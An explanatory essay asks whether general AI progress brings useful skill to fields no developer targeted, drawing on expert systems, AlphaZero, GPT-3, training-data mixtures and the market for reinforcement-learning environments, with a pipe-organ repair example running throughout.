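# Does general AI progress reach fields that no company targeted?

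## What does it mean for a skill to arrive without being targeted?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people use for many tasks, from writing software to explaining a tax form. Developers spend heavily to make these models good at a few things, above all programming and mathematics. Forecasters disagree about what happens in the thousands of other fields. The investment view is that useful skill arrives only, or almost only, where a developer pays for it. The spillover view is that general progress brings useful skill in many fields that nobody targeted.

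Targeting means deliberately spending on data, training tasks or tuning to make a model good at one thing. Spillover is improvement in a field that nobody targeted, from training aimed at something else or at nothing in particular. A niche is a field of work or knowledge too small, poor or obscure for an AI developer to target. Whether AI progress reaches untargeted fields matters to people who work in niches. It also matters for safety, because a model could gain a dangerous capability, such as skill at attacking computer systems or making biological weapons, that its developer never set out to train.

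### How a developer makes a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes development as a series of stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour and skills by giving it worked examples to imitate and by using reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. An RL environment is a practice setting with tasks, tools and an automatic way to score the result.

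A developer can target a field from the first stage of training onward. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of that name, describes how the company chose its pretraining data. The company scored each candidate mixture by a weighted sum: 50% programming, 17.5% mathematics, 17.5% science and engineering, 10% general knowledge and 5% multilingual material. The final mixture contained 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), of which 54.6% were code and 14.9% were general web text. An intermediate stage, mid-training, used a selection of the same material and raised the technical share further, to 55% code and 35% science and mathematics.

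Post-training has narrower aims. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist versions, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then merged them. A typical programming environment holds a real software project as it stood just before someone fixed a fault. The model can run commands and edit files, and it earns the reward if its work passes hidden tests. The company began with 102 million proposed code changes on the public site GitHub and ended with 265,617 working environments. Few trades have an archive like GitHub. Including a small subject in pretraining takes almost no extra work, but an RL environment for that subject needs someone to write the tasks and build the scorer, which developers partly buy from specialist firms.

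### Five degrees of targeting

Several cases fall between a skill that nobody thought about and one that a developer drilled. To tell them apart, suppose a pipe organ technician finds a note that keeps sounding when nobody is pressing a key, and someone asks a model to find the cause. Dirt may be holding a valve open, damp may have swollen a wooden part, or an electrical contact may have stuck.

| Degree of targeting | What went into training | The organ example |
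|---|---|---|
| No relevant data | Nothing on the field | No text about organs; the model has only general physics and mechanics to go on |
| Incidental data | Pretraining text that happens to cover the field | Repair manuals and forum threads came in with the rest of the web |
| Related training | Deliberate training in neighbouring skills | RL on engineering problems and car faults |
| Field training | Deliberate training in the field itself | Organ builders write practice cases, and a simulated organ has hidden faults to find |
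| Test training | The questions of the test itself | The model has practised on the very examination that later measures it |

Success with no relevant data, with incidental data or after related training counts as spillover. Field training and test training are targeting.

A little pretraining data on a subject may be much more useful than none. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) varied how much of a new context was in the pretraining data before RL began. RL could not transfer reasoning skill to that context without any exposure, but did so robustly with about 1%. That figure comes from a controlled experiment and does not convert easily to commercial models. One per cent of Microsoft AI's pretraining run would be 300 billion tokens, which is as much as all the company's distinct mathematics text and far more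 than has been written about organ repair. If commercial models do learn such subjects, either a far smaller share must be enough or neighbouring subjects must supply most of what is needed.

Incidental data also varies in kind. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the limits of automated AI research, points out that for most tasks the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed's example is the board game Dominion, which Anthropic's Claude can write about persuasively but doesn't play especially well. An organ manual is a description. A forum thread in which a technician reports each check and its result is much closer to a record, and a model might learn more from a dozen such threads than from a long handbook. Whether a model sees a given thread is partly luck. Microsoft AI trained on 4.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens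 of general web text it had available, so it could easily have left that thread out.

The same technical report includes a real case involving related training. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models) made up of jobs done by typing commands into a computer. Microsoft AI had no environments aimed at this kind of work, and attributes its model's score of 46% to broader training on software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.1%. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair much closer to what Microsoft AI had trained, where its model scored 73.5% and Claude scored 79.6%. This looks like partial spillover between closely related skills, since the software training already had the model typing commands. The uneven gap is also weak evidence by itself, because DeepSeek V3.2, from a different developer, had almost the same pair of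 scores as Microsoft's model.

A model can be trained on test questions by accident, and its higher scores can then be mistaken for spillover. Microsoft AI's researchers noticed that data meant to improve programming also raised scores on obscure general knowledge. They attribute such odd results to leaked test questions, which people often copy to GitHub along with the answers. The company deletes near-copies of known tests from its data and calls its methods imperfect.

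### Skill, reliability and product

A forecast that "AI will be able to diagnose organ faults by 2029" could refer to any of three events, which may happen years apart.

The earliest point at which a skill could be said to arrive is when a model can do the task if someone asks it well. Researchers call the search for a model's best performance elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines it for dangerous capabilities as looking for the score a model could probably reach with as much extra tuning, prompting or computing time as a motivated bad actor would apply. The paper says there is no clear point at which to stop. This matters here because a tester who tunes a model on fifty organ faults to bring out its hidden skill has also given it a little training in the field.

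Doing the task reliably is harder. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that 70% accuracy can mean two things. The model may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a technician can hand over those and keep the rest. Or it may fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, which makes it close to useless for unattended work. Narayanan's team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, the model's ability to tell whether it had succeeded, and how recoverable its failures were. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

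A skill is also different from a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat window, web access, filters and other software. A product for organ technicians might need sound recordings, wind-pressure readings and a parts catalogue, as well as a company that expected to earn money from a very small trade. Even if no such product exists, a general chatbot might already be able to find the fault. The investment view and the spillover view are both about useful skill, which requires some reliability but no dedicated product.

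### Strong and weak forms of the two views

The strong form of the investment view is that a field no one targets gets nothing of practical use, however good models become elsewhere. Reed comes close to this, arguing that AI systems get good at what they have a chance to practise, and that their scores don't reflect a single, growing general intelligence. The weak form is that general progress improves models somewhat in every field, enough for a plausible conversation about organs, but that professional-quality work still requires investment in each field.

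The strong spillover view is that a sufficiently general model becomes competent at nearly everything, and that targeting only makes this happen sooner. The weak version expects this in many fields, particularly those that share facts and methods with well-trained ones, and accepts that others will lag. People who hold the two weak forms may agree about most individual cases but disagree about how many fields reach a useful level without being targeted.

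In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel treats laboratories' spending on training models to use browsers, spreadsheets and slides as a sign that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Patel a different explanation in an interview. According to Video Highlight's summary of *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, RL environments are meant to build general skill through varied experience, as pretraining did through varied text, rather than to teach every skill one at a time. Reed finds the analogy weak and asks why the companies have not demonstrated it. The spending is consistent with both explanations, so the evidence has to come from what models can do in fields where no one paid for such training.

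### A formula for the disagreement

The following equation is an illustration. Nobody has estimated it, and the real relationship is certainly messier.

skill in a field = starting level + *w* × general capability + *v* × targeted investment

Here *w* is the amount of skill the field gains from each unit of general progress, and *v* is the amount it gains from each unit of targeting. Suppose a test of organ diagnosis is scored from 0 to 100, the starting level is 5, and nobody invests in the field. General capability, on some index, rises from 40 to 60. If *w* is 0.1, the score rises from 9 to 11. If *w* is 1.2, it rises from 53 to 77, and an organ technician has a useful assistant that no company planned. Under the strong investment view, *w* is near zero in every field, and under the strong spillover view, it is large in almost every field. Under the weak forms of these views, *w* is somewhere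 in between or varies by field.

The formula also shows why we can't answer the question from programming, the best-documented field. General capability and targeted investment have risen together there, so the same history fits a large *w* with a small *v*, or the reverse. In an untargeted niche, the investment term is zero, so only the *w* term remains.

Adding the terms is a simplification, because the return on targeting depends on what the model can already do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on two simple operations on five-digit strings. All three could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that chained operations, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL, two were still at zero. The third reached 48%, and it had already solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once before RL began. When Qu gave one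 of the failed models 100 worked examples of chains before RL, its success rate was 6%, and RL raised it to 45%. RL helped only when the model already succeeded sometimes. These are toy tasks, so the mechanism is more informative than the percentages. If this mechanism holds for large models, *v* should grow with general capability, and a field that once needed a company's budget might later need only a few hundred examples from a trade association.

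### What would count as evidence

Suppose an association of organ builders wrote 200 new fault cases, kept them off the internet and tested each new model from one developer on them. If scores rose over several generations with no organ training in between, that would support the spillover view, and more strongly if scores also rose in other unrelated niches. Flat scores during a period of rapid gains in programming would support the investment view. So would a sharp jump just after the developer bought organ data, if comparable niches did not improve. If scores rose in some niches and stayed flat in others, that would suggest that *w* varies by field, and it would then be useful to find out what the improving niches have in common.

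Both sides can explain away an unwelcome result. If a model succeeds, defenders of the investment view can nearly always find some related training behind the success, or suspect that a company targeted the skill secretly or by accident. If it fails, defenders of the spillover view can say that the testers asked badly, or that the next model will manage. For the test to be fair, both sides would have to commit beforehand to which kinds of training count as related, how much elicitation the testers may use, and what score an organ builder would call useful.

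## Why was earlier AI built one application at a time?

Until about 2020, the strong investment view was close to the truth. A program could do a job only if someone had paid to have it built for that job, and better chess programs did not help organ builders. Researchers could often reuse their methods in a new field, but they needed a new supply of whatever had made the old program skilful. In early systems this was human experts' time, and in later ones it was computing time or hand-labelled data.

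### Expert systems

An expert system imitates a specialist's judgement by applying rules that people have written. MYCIN, which a Stanford University group built in the 1970s, advised doctors on severe bacterial infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the group's account of the project, includes a typical rule. If a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism came from the blood, lived without oxygen and had probably entered through the gut, MYCIN concluded that it was *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.9 out of 1.

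A programmer called a knowledge engineer got such rules from specialists in a slow cycle. The specialist proposed a rule, and the engineer coded it and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken. The specialist then tried new cases until the program got one wrong, and they started again.

MYCIN eventually had 450 rules and about 1,000 other facts. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the same account, outside specialists who reviewed a set of hard cases disagreed with MYCIN's advice no more often than with the advice of Stanford's own infectious disease experts. But the program had no wider knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe systems of this kind as "sharply focused on a single task" and note that their rules often do not state the limits of their knowledge. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once told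 MYCIN that a male patient's sample was amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it.

The Stanford group then tested how much of the work it could avoid repeating. It took the medical knowledge out of MYCIN and kept the part that asked questions, chained rules together and explained conclusions. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes two systems built on this empty shell. SACON advised engineers on setting up a structural analysis program, for instance to study metal fatigue in an aircraft wing. The shell needed hardly any reprogramming, but SACON needed 170 new rules. These took about two months of an expert's time and about two more months to implement and test, or roughly four hours per rule. CLOT, a system for bleeding disorders, took only about 60 hours for 60 rules, but it was a prototype whose knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no specialist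 had refined it.

The shell suited problems in which a program weighs evidence for items on a fixed list, but the group stopped using it for some problems that required planning or close control over the order of steps. Even a new use within the same field could require more work. The group had hoped that MYCIN's rules would be enough to teach students about infections, but the rules left out most of the causes students needed to know to understand them.

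XCON shows how much work an expert system took in a single field. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used it to check orders for its VAX computers and work out where to put the 90 or so components of each machine. McDermott (1981) recounts in *The Formative Years* how he built the first version at Carnegie Mellon University in about three months, with 250 rules. It could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third. Five months later there were 750 rules, and most of the new ones dealt with special cases. In a test on 50 real orders, the program made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

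This work had taken less than one person-year, but Digital then set up a 12-person group to maintain the program, extend it and fit it into the company's procedures. Over the next eight months, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders, although roughly a fifth of those reports were mistaken. A closely related VAX model needed its own extension. Digital's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components, so adding them was a much bigger job.

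By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. If each change took two hours, the time SACON's builders needed to add a rule, that would be around 6,200 hours of work a year. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of Digital's experience, Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When Digital added XSEL, a companion program that helped salespeople choose components, it had to train more maintainers because XCON's had no time to spare. Digital could justify the expense because most of the computers it sold were one of a kind, and each needed configuring. Few trades had a problem so narrow and so valuable. Some critics see the same pattern in today's purchases of RL environments.

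### Programs that played one game

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was even more specialised. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute its success partly to a chip that searched chess positions, a complex function for evaluating them and a database of grandmaster games. The machine contained 480 of these chips, as Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, and the original version had taken more than three years to design. For another game, IBM could have reused some general ideas about parallel search, but it would have needed new chips, a new evaluation function and new records of expert play.

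The programs that mastered the board game Go relied much more on learning. After AlphaGo beat the best human players, its developer, DeepMind, built AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced it as a single method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program built around hand-written chess knowledge, though it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

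AlphaZero used a general method, but each trained network was specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. DeepMind also designed the network's input and output by hand for each game. Moving to a new game therefore meant encoding its board and moves, then training again from the beginning. Most of this repeated work was computation, since no grandmaster had to supply rules for playing well.

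This saved a great deal, but it depended on games like chess having exact rules and undisputed results, which let a computer generate millions of practice games and score them automatically. In effect, every board game comes with its own RL environment, whereas a developer working on organ repair would have had to build one.

### New labels for every task

Most commercial AI of the 2010s used supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Software for reading handwriting, for instance, learned from images of words paired with correct transcriptions. The method doesn't require specialists to explain their reasoning, only to give the right answer for many thousands of examples.

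Suppose a developer wanted a model to identify organ faults from sound recordings. If it needed 10,000 recordings, and a technician took 15 minutes to diagnose each one, labelling would take 2,500 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost $150,000 before any training or testing. The model could only sort recordings into the categories the technicians had used. If customers then asked how urgent each repair was, technicians would have to label the recordings again for urgency. A model for pianos would also need new recordings.

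By the late 2010s, researchers could reuse part of this work across tasks. They pretrained a language model on a large body of text and then tuned a copy of it for each task. Each copy started with some knowledge of language, but tuning it still typically took thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples.

### What a small field could afford

Some invented figures illustrate why so many fields got nothing. Suppose software for diagnosing faults in pipe organs would be worth $300,000 in total to everyone who would ever use it. If a purpose-built system costs $2 million, nobody will build it, because even a developer who captured all of that value would lose $1.7 million. If someone can adapt an existing general model for $5,000, the software is easily worth having, even though the organ trade is no larger than before.

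Somebody still has to pay for the general model. Suppose it costs $1 billion, and there are 10,000 niches worth $300,000 each. With purpose-built systems, none of these niches is served. Adapting the general model to all of them costs $50 million and creates $3 billion of value, which leaves $1.95 billion after all costs. The developer therefore has a strong reason to want the model adapted widely. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many organisations share the same AI components, points out that models this expensive pay off only through repeated use. In practice, a few large markets such as programming may cover the whole $1 billion, and then each niche only has to cover its own $5,000 adaptation cost.

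Something similar happened in electronics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, quote a 1975 textbook on why digital chips were replacing mechanical parts. Clock gears come in many sizes, so no single gear sells in enormous numbers. A digital clock slows its signal with a chain of standard switching circuits, identical to those in a computer. This is clumsy, since a few gears can do the same job, but mass production made the circuits so cheap that it didn't matter. Similarly, a general model that knows about tax law and French poetry is a clumsy tool for finding a stuck valve.

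The low price of adaptation matters only if the result is good enough to use. At $80 an hour, the 60 hours of work on CLOT would have cost $4,800, and they produced a medical student's outline of bleeding disorders. For $5,000 of adaptation to produce something better, the general model must already have most of the skill, which means *w* in the earlier formula has to be large.

### GPT-3 and foundation models

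*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gave the first widely noticed evidence that adapting a model to a new task could take this little work. The paper introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten times as many as any comparable model before it. The researchers described each task in ordinary text, usually with a few worked examples, and had the model continue the text, without tuning it for individual tasks. An organ technician could have typed in three descriptions of faults with their causes, then a fourth description, and GPT-3 would have suggested a cause. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Moving to another field means typing different text, so the only work to repeat is writing the prompt and checking the answers.

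GPT-3 sometimes performed nearly as well as the best models tuned for a particular test. On other tests it did poorly, and some results were hard to interpret because its training data might have included test questions. Anyone who could afford a specialist model still had good reason to build one. People who could not afford one had the most to gain from GPT-3, provided they could tell a good answer from a bad one.

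*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by a large group at Stanford, examined the implications and gave these models their name. It used two terms for what had changed, emergence and homogenization.

A behaviour is emergent if it arises from training without anyone having explicitly constructed it. Schneider (2022) gives the standard example in *Foundation models in brief*. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Emergence need not be sudden, though later writers often use the word for abrupt jumps in ability. The term is close to "spillover" as used here, but it doesn't specify how much relevant text the model had seen or whether the skill is reliable. According to the Stanford report, developers have trouble predicting these models' weaknesses because they don't train them for any particular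 task. Unplanned strengths should be hard to predict for the same reason.

Homogenization means that a few shared methods and models replace many separate ones. MYCIN, XCON and Deep Blue had very little in common, so improving one did not improve the others. When thousands of applications use the same model, an improvement or a defect in it can reach all of them at once. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) adds that developers may become locked into a single way of building AI. The Stanford report also uses "homogenization" to mean that results become more alike, and *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) applies this sense to schools. A few companies' choices of training data and tasks could push teachers everywhere towards the same methods and materials. A small field that uses AI built for other purposes has little say in those choices.

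### Why products may arrive later than skill

A general model removes much of the cost of entering a new field, but some costs remain. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the electric motor, as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes invention in those industries more worthwhile. Those inventions in turn make the technology more valuable.

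Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1900 and over 80% by 1930. In a steam-driven factory, belts and shafts carried power from a central engine, so owners had to group machines by how much power they needed. Electricity made power cheaper, and small motors let owners put each machine wherever the work required it, but the factories had to be redesigned. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a later model of the same process, predicts that output will grow slowly or even fall until enough complementary investments like this redesign are in place.

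The two sides may also wait for each other. Better motors make it more profitable to redesign factories, and redesigned factories increase demand for better motors. But neither side collects the full benefit of its own work or knows what the other is planning. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late".

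The medical program MYCIN gave advice as good as the Stanford specialists', but its builders never tried it on the hospital wards and largely stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about data that other computers in the same building already held. The program also ran only on research machines that hospitals didn't have. Its builders later said they had been naive to assume that the world would adopt a program if it performed well enough.

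A modern chatbot avoids several of these obstacles, since it accepts questions in ordinary language and runs on a phone. But a company that wanted to monitor a hundred organs would still need microphones, repair records and someone to take responsibility for wrong diagnoses, none of which a better model provides. A forecaster who judges general models' skill in a field by the products available there will therefore tend to underestimate that skill.

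## Why do some forecasters expect skills only where laboratories pay for them?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that general models earned little outside programming because they lacked the skills, not because companies were slow to use skills the models already had. Borrowing a point from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he noted that skilled immigrants start doing useful work at once, without the economy having to reorganise around them. Factory owners had to rebuild for the electric motor, but a capable new employee can adapt to a factory as it is. An AI that learned as people do should be even easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes.

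### Patel's argument from spending

Patel's main evidence was what AI laboratories buy. A whole supply chain of companies now builds RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. His argument runs as follows:

- Laboratories pay heavily to build particular skills, such as spreadsheet work, into their models.
- They would not pay if they expected the models soon to pick up such skills by themselves, as people do.
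- Laboratories understand their own models well enough for their expectations to count as evidence.
- Therefore models will probably keep generalising poorly, and useful skill will arrive mainly where somebody builds it in.

Patel did not state the point about laboratories' understanding, but without it his argument would show only what they believe. He also considered the reply that laboratories are training these skills as a step toward an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the learning problem. He answered that building such a researcher does not require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so the slide training suggests that laboratories expect to need it.

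A dinner conversation shows what Patel thought was missing. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel thought the reply missed the difficulty, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and her next small task will be different. A separate training pipeline for every such task would cost more than it saved, whereas a human assistant learns from a few corrections.

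The macrophage example is about learning on the job, which is not quite the same as spillover. A model might know a lot about church organs from general training and still have no way to learn, over several visits, that a damp wall causes most of the trouble in one church. It would be a useful adviser to the organ technician but a poor replacement. The example is therefore stronger evidence against forecasts of fully automated jobs than against forecasts of useful help in untargeted fields.

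### What laboratories buy

Most contracts for RL environments are secret, but there is good evidence that the sums are large. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. They also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That report doesn't establish that Anthropic spent the money, though the market has certainly grown since. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, puts the whole training-data industry at $10 billion.

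Sellers usually supply an environment with tasks. The environment might be a working copy of Excel, and a task might be to build a table of revenue by region. An automatic grader then compares the table with a reference answer. The figures below come from Barber and Denain, who took the computing estimate from Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering environments to leading laboratories.

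| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Computing time to train on one task | About $2,400 |

At these prices, people in a niche field cannot expect a laboratory to buy practice tasks for them. Suppose that organ diagnosis needed 200 tasks. Writing them would cost $40,000 at the bottom of the range, and training on them would cost another $480,000. If software for finding organ faults is worth $300,000 to all its users together, as in the earlier example, the laboratory would lose money even without the cost of building the simulated organ.

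Laboratories started with mathematics and programming because a computer can easily check the answers. When Barber and Denain wrote, the main growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. One founder told them that laboratories favour work that is both valuable and quantifiable. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments. They found projects in chip design, accounting and medical records, and rising spending on photography, music and design. Sellers also divide fields more and more finely; invertedpassion gives the example of a single workflow for cross-border leveraged buyouts, a narrow specialty within private equity.

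Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that better reinforcement learning environments drove a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025, so forecasters shouldn't expect them to push progress above the existing trend. If that is right, the trend already reflects a good deal of targeted investment, and a forecaster who extends it to organ repair, which has had no such investment, will be too optimistic.

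### The comparison with expert systems

Patel quoted Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, who called this spending "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems used rules drawn from specialists' thinking, whereas companies now pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and examples of reasoning, then train a model on them. Millidge inferred that models still lack the central ability to learn that a truly general AI would need, and moved his forecasts slightly later.

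Mechanize's working routine resembles the cycle that produced MYCIN's rules. Reed cites the company's own description, in which one engineer spends about a week on an environment that addresses one failure in a leading model.

But unlike an expert system, which started with no knowledge of its field, a model must already have some for an environment to be useful. RL works by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, as Qu found in a toy experiment. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solved at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Much of what a laboratory pays for is therefore improvement in a skill that the model had begun to learn in earlier training, possibly without anyone intending it.

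XCON also needed constant rewriting, whereas Kourabi and Patel report that a laboratory buys a cloned website once and reuses it for later models, although the copy can become outdated. The purchased tasks all train one network, so practice with spreadsheets could in principle help it with accounting.

Millidge has since raised a different worry in a September 2026 podcast discussion, which 张 summarises in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. He said that AI might excel on every benchmark and still be held back by a persistent gap between simulation and the real world. A model that has mastered a simulated organ with twelve programmed faults could easily fail on a real, old one that three firms have rewired.

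### Other reasons to pay

A laboratory might pay for a skill even if it expected its models to generalise well. Suppose a model completes 60% of spreadsheet tasks. General progress would raise this to 80% in a year, while $5 million spent on training environments would raise it to 90% in three months. A company that sells to offices would buy the environments, because its customers want reliable work now and its rivals may offer it sooner. In the earlier formula, a large *v* justifies the purchase whatever the value of *w*. The same reasoning explains the consultants' slides, because a laboratory that hopes to automate AI research needs revenue in the meantime.

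Patel anticipated the related objection that, even if a model could learn a skill on the job, teaching it once in training would be more efficient than having every copy relearn it for every customer. He agreed that this makes sense for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he argued that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company or situation, that people underestimate how many of these there are, and that models have no robust and efficient way to learn them.

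This is a good answer to anyone who expects a few hundred purchased skills to add up to an automated economy. But it also weakens the argument from spending, because if teaching common tools in advance is sensible anyway, buying an Excel environment is weak evidence of how well models generalise. For the local, changing tasks that laboratories don't buy environments for, Patel relied on his observation of what models could do.

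The spending is even less informative about niche fields. Laboratories choose valuable fields with checkable results, and they would choose the same fields whether *w* for organ repair was 0 or 1.2. Their choices therefore don't show that AI can't improve in the fields they leave out.

The number of similar environments a laboratory buys may be better evidence of how well skills generalise than the total it spends. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. This gives some support to Patel's suspicion that models generalise poorly, because a handful would have been enough if practice on one site had taught the model to use all the others. But a browsing agent is not much use unless it can also handle the many sites that nobody copied, so the purchase makes commercial sense only if a few hundred examples teach the model something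 about the rest of the web. That would be spillover, but only between similar sites and after many examples.

### Fields that leave nothing to practise on

Reed argues for the investment view on the grounds that models need practice and most fields have left no record of the work to practise on. This argument does not depend on what laboratories believe. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI's progress in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Most fields are in that position today, with no equivalent of GitHub for tasks such as closing a funding round or negotiating with an armed group.

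Reed argues that even a thousandfold gain in data efficiency would achieve nothing where the relevant data doesn't exist, in answer to the usual objection that future models will learn from far less data. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because its builders, human or AI, would need a way to tell real success from apparent success. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. In business, the right answer may depend on what customers prefer, which nobody can know until they choose. He concludes that models will have to acquire most skills through use in the real economy, and that laboratories may set out to take over industries one at a time.

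Reed also quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who observes that each increase in scale used to bring a bundle of new capabilities, but "now we put in the work to unlock each one". If so, *w* has fallen since GPT-3, and that model's unplanned skills are a poor guide to the present. OpenAI's recent history fits this account. Kourabi and Patel report that it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. But they also report that OpenAI had by then fixed its problems with pretraining, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all gained significantly from doing more of it. The bundles of new skills may therefore have stopped only temporarily, and only at OpenAI.

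Reed was writing about superintelligence, a much higher standard than useful skill. His examples include designing better drones for Ukraine's war effort and running a very large company, where success means outdoing capable opponents. Finding a stuck valve doesn't require outdoing an opponent. The physics is well known, some relevant text exists, and the technician can hear whether the repair has worked. Reed's argument is strongest for competitive fields that depend on hidden preferences, and much weaker for physical diagnosis. He also says his claim about data is partly a guess, and that he may be underrating how well RL generalises.

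Reed's own solution could even help niches that no laboratory has chosen. If organ technicians used an ordinary chatbot and told it which suggestions had worked, their conversations would gradually form the record the field lacks. A company that trained on its users' conversations in bulk would include this record without deciding to target organs.

### Why a seller of environments expects broad skill

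Mechanize's founders agree with much of this diagnosis but not with the forecast. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, wrote that the performance of RL-trained models fell quickly outside the situations in their training tasks. They blamed the small number and narrow range of those tasks. They expected RL training across thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, as training on a large and varied body of text had done with GPT-3.

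The founders estimated how many more tasks RL would need to match the scale of leading models' pretraining. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Matching pretraining would require tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work, well over a thousand times as much. No one could write all of those tasks by hand, so the founders proposed replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new program that behaves identically. The internet contains a great deal of software to copy, and a computer can compare the two programs automatically.

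The proposed tasks are varied, but all of them are in software. Barnett and colleagues hoped that copying programs would teach habits useful elsewhere, such as following instructions exactly, noticing earlier mistakes and persisting for weeks. They doubted this would be enough for open-ended work, and wrote that even sophisticated AI programmers might not be competent managers or planners outside software. Their forecast therefore supports broad spillover among tasks that a computer can score, but they were much more cautious about everything else.

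Mechanize had an obvious commercial interest in the idea that laboratories need vastly more environments. Other companies that sell environments have begun to publish evidence for the same idea. For example, *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Surge AI, reports gains beyond the training tasks.

In August 2026, Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $500 million in April, and Dwarkesh Patel was one of its backers, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google completed the hiring by September. Google was trying to catch up in programming, so the deal suggests that it did not expect general progress to close the gap quickly enough,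 even in the most contested field.

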